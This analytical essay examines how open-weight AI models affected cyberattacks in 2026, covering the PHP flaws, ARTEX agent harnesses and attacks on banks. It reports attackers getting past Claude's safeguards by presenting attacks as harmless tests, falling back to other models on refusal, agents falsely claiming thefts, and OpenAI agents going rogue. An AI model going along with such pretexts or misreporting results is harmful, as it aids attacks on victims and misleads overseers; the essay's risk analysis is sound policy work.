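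Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computation, and the fastest took 12 hours. But Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the whole Firefox project, including building a realistic test environment, so the first attack would cost a newcomer much more than $1,000. Spending about the same amount on Chrome produced no successful attack. GLM-5.3 also needed a second, unpublished flaw to attack the most recent versions of Firefox. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27.

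The study is good evidence that an open-weight model can exploit the patch gap in at least one major browser. It is weaker evidence about other software or about how many people will suffer attacks. The attacker still has to get victims to visit the page, for instance. Ament and colleagues also do not say whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

The patch gap makes it riskier to use an adaptation buffer to find as many flaws as possible. Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, which also gives defenders early access to frontier models, produce fixes that attackers can study. If a thousand fixes reach 95% of users, those users are safer, but attackers can use the fixes to work out how to attack the other 5%. Medical devices and industrial control systems are especially likely to be in that 5%, because their owners can often update them only at fixed times. Help Net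 Security reports that Google has already found attackers who let an AI agent turn a new patch into a working attack without human help.

Developers can narrow the gap by publishing a fix only when it is ready to ship. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but that may still be too slow. If fixes become public at random times during the week, users wait an average of three and a half days for the next release, whereas GLM-5.3 needed at most two days. Xiao and colleagues suggest reducing flaws by rewriting important software in languages that prevent common memory errors. That would help more in the long run, but rewriting a browser takes far longer than patching it.

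### Preparing for biological attacks

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to list possible defences by dividing the path to harm into five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, this causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Restrictions on AI act on the first two steps, while adaptation reduces the harm that a capability does once people have it.

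Adaptation takes three forms. *Avoidance* makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive, *defence* stops it from causing the initial harm, and *remedy* limits the damage afterwards. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write fraudulent emails that trick a company's staff into revealing secrets. The company can hide its employees' contact details (avoidance), train them to recognise such emails (defence), and keep some false documents among the real ones so that stolen files are less useful (remedy).

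Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and a gradual loss of control to AI. The framework also works for biological threats if we treat the first infections as the initial harm. The table compares the paper's examples for cyberterrorism with biological measures that either Toner or Kapoor and Narayanan propose.

| Kind of adaptation | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Engineered pathogen |
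|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Better detection of intruders, international justice agreements | Screening of DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials |
| Defence | AI-assisted security, sharing of information | Stockpiled protective equipment, vaccines against many strains |
| Remedy | Backup infrastructure, repair plans, compensation | Early detection of outbreaks, rapid production of vaccines and treatments |

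Most of the biological measures are slow. Screening is probably the quickest, because governments can require DNA companies to check their orders. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check properly, and models are getting better at evading the checks. Protective equipment is simple to make, but a country needs enough for millions of people and has to replace it when it expires. Vaccines are likely to take longest. Amodei expects biological defences to take years at best, and scientists haven't yet invented some of the most useful ones, such as a universal flu vaccine.

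The buffer for this capability may already have ended. If OpenAI was right to treat ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, the lag was probably about ten months, from August 2025 to the release of GLM-5.2. Toner's earlier warning would add some time, but hardly enough for a vaccine programme that takes several years.

Preparation that isn't finished in time can still do a lot of good. Suppose screening, protective equipment and early detection each independently halve the chance that an attempted attack becomes a catastrophe. Together they reduce that chance to an eighth of its original level. A country with only two of them in place when the lag ends still reduces it to a quarter.

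### Restricting access or building resilience

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience, which they define as the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They argue that if restricting access to models delays the spread of a capability by only a few months, preparing for that spread should be the priority. Resilience also helps against attackers who don't use AI, and it avoids restricting companies for what others might do with their models. They accept mild restrictions that give defenders more time, such as voluntary tests before a model's release.

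They call Glasswing important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies often can't defend themselves. They propose funding AI-assisted security testing for these institutions and rewards for people who find flaws in their systems. Such funding is a sensible response to the shortage of people that slowed Glasswing.

The weakest part of Kapoor and Narayanan's case is its reliance on government action, since they admit that the United States has a poor record on resilience. Building resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, while the president can act alone to restrict a few AI companies. The time needed to build a defence therefore includes the time Congress needs to agree on it, which could easily be longer than the lag.

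Hendrycks and colleagues would instead deny terrorists access to dangerous models by tracking chips, guarding weights and training models to refuse harmful requests. This plan makes most sense for biology, where one successful attack could kill millions and the defences aren't ready. But Toner points out that the models it has to control become cheaper every year.

Toner and the people who call for AI nonproliferation may disagree less than it seems. She says that when she presses them, many turn out to want to delay open releases by a year or two so that defenders can adapt, which is close to her own view. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception, since they say explicitly that they want to block access indefinitely.

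For pathogens, a delay looks better than a permanent ban or no restriction. A lag of a year or two is plausible if the main Chinese developers stop publishing models with pathogen-related capabilities. That might be enough time to improve DNA screening and stockpile equipment, though probably not to develop new vaccines. The backlog of unfixed flaws in open-source software suggests that the delay will only be useful if someone pays for the preparations.

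Toner concedes that her approach may fail even if governments take it seriously. A buffer could be too short or a defence too difficult, and very fast AI progress could create several new threats at once. Suppose each defence takes three years to build. If a new dangerous capability appears every two years, governments have one or two projects under way at any time. If one appears every six months, they have six, competing for the same experts and money. If several threats do arrive at once within a few years, alongside economic disruption and the danger of losing control of AI, Toner writes, "I don't particularly like our chances."

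A cap on frontier development could make defences easier to prepare, even if it didn't stop existing capabilities from spreading. New dangers would appear less often, so governments would have fewer defences to build at once.

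## What followed the release of exploit-building open models

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it warned that similar capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and that the fallout "could be severe". After Z.ai published GLM-5.3 at the end of August, Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attacks. They concluded that the release significantly increased the hacking capabilities available to criminals.

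Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought such warnings were exaggerated. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview itself in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden jump in risk. A wave of hacks and emergency fixes followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on October 30, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his claim but admitted he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how companies maintain software.

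Both predictions are hard to test. "Could be severe" rules out almost nothing, and "more or less fine" allows for a clear increase in attacks. Lambert's claim is also about April, while GLM-5.3 came out nearly five months after Mythos Preview. By then, Mozilla and other companies had used Mythos Preview to fix many flaws, so a calm September would not show that an April release would have been harmless. But criminals in April also did not yet have the attack software that became popular in the autumn.

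### The PHP flaws and the rise in disclosures

Security specialists named the month "Black October", and its best-known event involved PHP, a programming language. According to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, about 70% of websites whose server language can be identified use PHP. On October 20, PHP's maintainers announced an emergency update for two flaws that could let an attacker take control of a server.

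The computer scientist Vaishnavi Sundararajan writes that people had suggested as early as 2004 that such an attack might be possible, but nobody could make it work. In 2026, the AI firm Calif succeeded with OpenAI's models, and Google's security company Wiz did so with Google's own. thezvi quotes a software engineer whose team had heard only that something was wrong with PHP. The team found the same problem that night by telling a frontier model little more than to find bad vulnerabilities.

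Anyone else with access to those models might have done the same. Amazon saw attackers exploiting the flaws on October 17, four days before the fix, though it is unclear what tools they used. Details then leaked more than six hours before the update was ready. The internet company Cloudflare saw attempted attacks rise from thousands to millions. Several governments took websites offline as a precaution, as did the Internet Archive, which was back within a day.

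Some attempts may have failed, and nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how many PHP sites were broken into. Some owners will remain exposed for a long time. In a sample of large PHP sites that thezvi cites, 46% of those that revealed their version were running one that the maintainers no longer support, and only some of these versions received minimal fixes.

PHP was part of a much larger rise in disclosed flaws. According to the Center for AI Safety, Google's threat intelligence team found that the number of flaws made public each month had doubled during 2026 because of AI. Epoch AI counts only significant flaws reported by some of the biggest technology companies and open-source projects. Mother Jones says that count has risen from a couple of dozen a month a few years ago to about 600 now.

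These counts measure disclosure rather than damage. When a defender finds and repairs a flaw, users are safer once they install the fix, while a flaw known only to criminals isn't counted. Microsoft's October update fixed more than 1,400 flaws, a record at the time, and defenders had apparently found many of them with Claude. That is mostly good news for people who update promptly. But disclosure does cause some damage because of the patch gap, and in PHP's case the leak gave attackers a head start.

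The PHP flaws are also poor evidence against open weights, because defenders found them with closed models and would have found them the same way if nobody had published a capable open one.

### Attacks run by AI agents

In July 2026, a developer published ARTEX, a program for testing computer security. The operator connects a separate AI model, sets a goal, and leaves a group of agents to plan and carry out the attack. Software of this kind is called a harness. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike compares the model to a car's engine and the harness to the rest of the car.

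The developer withdrew the code on October 8 after reports of abuse, but others already had copies. By late November, researchers had counted more than 130 variants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*. Harnesses therefore spread much like open-weight models, and nobody can recall them either.

Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counted 1,608 live ARTEX systems on the public internet, not all of which belong to criminals. Ten were so badly configured that researchers could read their databases and follow whole campaigns.

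*Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that from October 14 to 29, agents running on open DeepSeek and Kimi models attacked ten unofficial services that sign iPhone apps. The operator mostly asked how things were going. The agents stole more than 300 signing certificates, three of which were usable. They processed about 36 billion tokens at an estimated cost of $700 to $1,500, or 2 to 4 cents per million tokens. Each usable certificate cost roughly $230 to $500, which a petty criminal could afford.

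In another campaign, agents spent about five days collecting 190,000 sets of login details for a mobile game. A sample suggested that around 6,000 still worked. A third operator told agents to steal cryptocurrency and gave them 292 objectives. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that these agents sent over 400,000 messages and earned nothing. Some agents misread a "success" message from a website and claimed thefts that had never happened.

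DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the ten servers. Three servers also had American models. Check Point saw safeguards interfere only when an operator was using Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and that operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models.

DeepSeek's Flash models are cheap, but V4.1 Flash completely failed Anthropic's internal exploit-building test. The agents could still succeed because many targets had weak passwords or databases that anyone could open. This supports Saxe's view that exploit building was the less important threshold for ordinary crime. But criminals who leave their own databases exposed may not be typical, and more careful ones might use stronger models.

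The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on November 13. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that the bureau also found DeepSeek's Flash models were the most popular with attackers, though its analysis may rest partly on the same servers. The alert mentions attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. CrowdStrike found that the attacker had used ARTEX alongside Claude, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*. The alert also mentions an attack through the software company ConnectWise that gave intruders access to more than 2,250 of its customers' clients. Microsoft attributed that attack to a group aligned with the Chinese state.

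### The attacks on Latin American banks

On October 21, the security start-up Straiker reported that a group called CyberCartel had used AI agents against more than 400 financial institutions in Latin America. According to SBS's *AI 에이전트, 중남미 금융사 400곳 자동 해킹*, an agent running on Grok gathered information about the targets, four agents running on Claude models worked out how to attack them, and another Claude model directed the operation. CyberCartel got past safeguards by describing the attacks as harmless tests. If Claude still refused, the system passed the job to Moonshot's Kimi. If Kimi also refused, the system used ready-made malware.

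The CyberCartel hacking gang used models available to ordinary customers and doesn't appear to have used Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks*.

The figure of 400 is the number of targets. DonanımHaber's *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı* points out that Straiker did not say how many institutions the group had broken into or how much money it had taken. Straiker did find a database of 4,493 records, including 903 account numbers. Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026) cautions that nobody has independently confirmed the extent of the damage.

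Counting targets as victims can greatly inflate the harm. According to The Vanguard USA, CrowdStrike said a Chinese group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. Juno News' *AI cyberattacks target banks worldwide* describes what seems to be the same campaign, but reports more than 200 targets and only nine confirmed breaches.

For some of the most damaging events, nobody has publicly identified a model. On October 29, hackers stole about $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*. Many people blame a North Korean group, but large cryptocurrency thefts were common before AI agents existed. It is also unclear whether the hackers who attacked refrigerators in French supermarkets used AI, though researchers showed that it could help build exploits for the same refrigeration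 system in 28 minutes for about $6.

| Event in 2026 | Models | Known harm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP flaws | Closed models from OpenAI and Google found them; attackers' models unknown | Websites offline, millions of attempted attacks | thezvi, Sundararajan |
| Latin American financial institutions | Claude and Grok (closed), Kimi (open) as fallback | 4,493 records found; number of breaches unknown | SBS, Infobae |
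| South Korean financial institutions | Claude (closed) | Data on about 67,000 people | Infosecurity Magazine, The Vanguard USA |
| iPhone signing services | DeepSeek and Kimi (open) | Over 300 certificates stolen, three usable | Spider's Web |
| ConnectWise | Not named | Access to over 2,250 clients | The Vanguard USA |
| Binance | Not named | About $6 billion stolen | The Business Times |

ARTEX remained popular in November. Microsoft reported on November 25 that several Chinese and North Korean state groups had started using it. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using*, attackers apparently used it to steal data from the CIA and two other American intelligence bodies. The European Commission also had to shut down two staff applications after an attack with ARTEX. Again, the report does not name the models.

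### What closed models failed to prevent and what open ones added

The attacks in Latin America and South Korea show that keeping a model's weights private doesn't keep criminals from using it. A law that banned only open-weight models would have left both groups with their main tool. People who want to control the frontier itself can fairly cite these cases, because the criminals used closed models to which companies sold public access. Tighter restrictions may work better, since CyberCartel apparently did not get access to Mythos.

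But Anthropic could at least revoke the credential CyberCartel was using, whereas nobody can cut off a criminal's access to a copy of Kimi on their own server.

An open model can make this kind of enforcement much less effective even if it is worse than the closed one. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, Claude carries out 70 and refuses 30, and that Kimi can do half of any set of tasks. An attacker using both models completes 85 tasks (70 with Claude and 15 with Kimi). If Anthropic then cuts the attacker off, the number falls to 50. Without Kimi, the attacker would be left with only what ordinary malware could do.

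However, attackers who use a Chinese model don't necessarily download it. Check Point based its cost estimate on the prices DeepSeek charges to run the model on its own computers. If the operators did pay DeepSeek, it could have cut them off, and its low prices and weak safeguards helped them more than its open weights did. Amazon also found a campaign in which attackers stole access keys for AI services and used those services to search for more keys. They would have had less need for stolen keys if they had run a downloaded model on their own chips.

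Some evidence suggests that criminals have moved towards open models. In July, Check Point's Sergey Shykevich told Defense One (2026) that hackers still mainly used the major commercial providers. By November, Chinese models dominated on ten servers his company had examined. This could be a real change, but the servers all ran one program with a Chinese-language interface, so they are not a fair sample of the world's hackers.

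Open models also helped defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to contain July's attack by OpenAI's agents (Shen, 2026, *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*). The Internet Archive used Claude to repair its old PHP versions, then tested the repairs with simulated attacks by models running on its own machines. Any estimate of the harm open weights do to society should subtract the harm from attacks they prevented.

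### Acceleration or a step change

Lambert expected only an acceleration, in which attacks become more frequent without becoming a new kind of threat. In a step change, attackers could do something they couldn't do before, or the damage would jump to a new level.

Most of the evidence so far suggests that AI is speeding up existing kinds of attack. Microsoft says ARTEX uses existing tools and techniques (Help Net Security, *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework*, 2026). One group went from choosing its targets to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and in another case an agent went from searching public code for passwords to stealing data in five minutes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says such tools are easy to detect because they generate so much traffic, but warns that later ones may be stealthier. Meyers said in December that the AI tools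 had produced no new types of vulnerability, so defenders know how to respond.

In late November, Reuters published a survey of 16 companies that help hacking victims, insure them or sell security technology. Most reported a sharp rise in October, many by 30% to 100% compared with a year earlier or with the rest of 2026. Kroll reported a 72% increase and Booz Allen Hamilton a 27% increase. Sophos and Huntress saw no increase over the previous October. Rapid7 handled 41% more incidents, but no more severe ones.

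These numbers make it likely that attacks increased, but they can't show by how much. Some of the companies counted incidents and others counted calls for help, and news about PHP may have prompted more people to call. The companies also benefit if customers are worried. But a company already at full capacity will miss some of the increase if it counts only the cases it accepts.

Lambert interprets the strain on these companies as the system working, but that is true only while they can still take on new cases. Suppose they can handle 100 cases a month and usually get 90. If attacks rise by 30%, they get 117 and have to turn 17 victims away. The Israeli company Sygnia said that on October 29 alone, it rejected as many victims as it had between January and June. More frequent attacks can therefore cause a jump in damage even if the attacks are of familiar kinds.

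The number of possible attackers may have changed more than their methods. Meyers says that hacking now takes only intent, because the tools supply the skill. This is probably an exaggeration, given the campaign that earned nothing. But Check Point's other cases suggest that people can now steal thousands of passwords with little work of their own.

By early December, there were no reports of AI-assisted hackers causing a long failure of a power grid or a national payment system. Wilson, in *What happened in Black October?*, likewise finds no radical shift in the scale of damage hackers can inflict. Lambert's October post distinguishes between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down. The evidence so far mostly fits the first outcome, though Europe's disabled staff applications and America's stolen intelligence data fall somewhere in between.

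### How to isolate the effect of open weights

GLM-5.3 came out at the end of August and reported attacks rose in October, but this timing alone doesn't show that GLM-5.3 was responsible. ARTEX had appeared in July, closed models were also improving, and Rapid7 describes a rise in attacks that lasted all year. If Rapid7's count was already up 30% from a year earlier when GLM-5.3 came out, October's 41% year-on-year rise means a further increase of only about 8% from everything that changed afterwards.

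Criminals were also using open models for hacking before GLM-5.3. In a campaign that Palo Alto Networks analysed, the attacker used DeepSeek as the main offensive tool. The attacker had also set up GLM-5, an older Z.ai model, which suggests the campaign began before GLM-5.3 was available.

To tell whether open weights contributed to an attack, investigators would need to record which model and version carried out each step, and whether the attacker ran it privately or through a company that could have blocked it. They would also need to repeat the step with the best closed model the attacker could realistically have used. If that model refuses or fails while the open one succeeds, the open weights made a difference. If both succeed, the attacker probably didn't need them.

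Researchers could also compare types of attack. If GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits matters, attacks that depend on new exploits should have increased more after August than attacks that use stolen passwords. ARTEX can automate both types, so this comparison would remove some of ARTEX's effect. One release still wouldn't be enough evidence, because many other things changed that autumn, but the same pattern after several open releases would be much more convincing. Insurers' records of money lost and days of disruption would measure damage better than counts of flaws or attempted attacks, provided insurers measured losses and disruption the same way before and after each release.

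A few months without a catastrophe would be weak evidence against the view that hackers will eventually cause one. If they had a 10% chance of causing one each year, three months would pass without one about 97% of the time. Even if the chance were 50% a year, the figure would be about 84%.

Attackers also take time to adopt new tools. About three months passed between the publication of ARTEX and the surge in attacks. If criminals are equally slow to use GLM-5.3's more difficult skills, the effects would only have begun to appear at the end of November.

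A few bad months don't prove much about the long run either. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model suggests that attacks may decline once defenders have found most of the flaws. Lambert expects the number of discovered flaws to level off eventually. Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote in October that things would get a lot worse first and that defenders needed to hold on for about 18 months. If he is right, the autumn of 2026 was the start of a difficult but temporary period.
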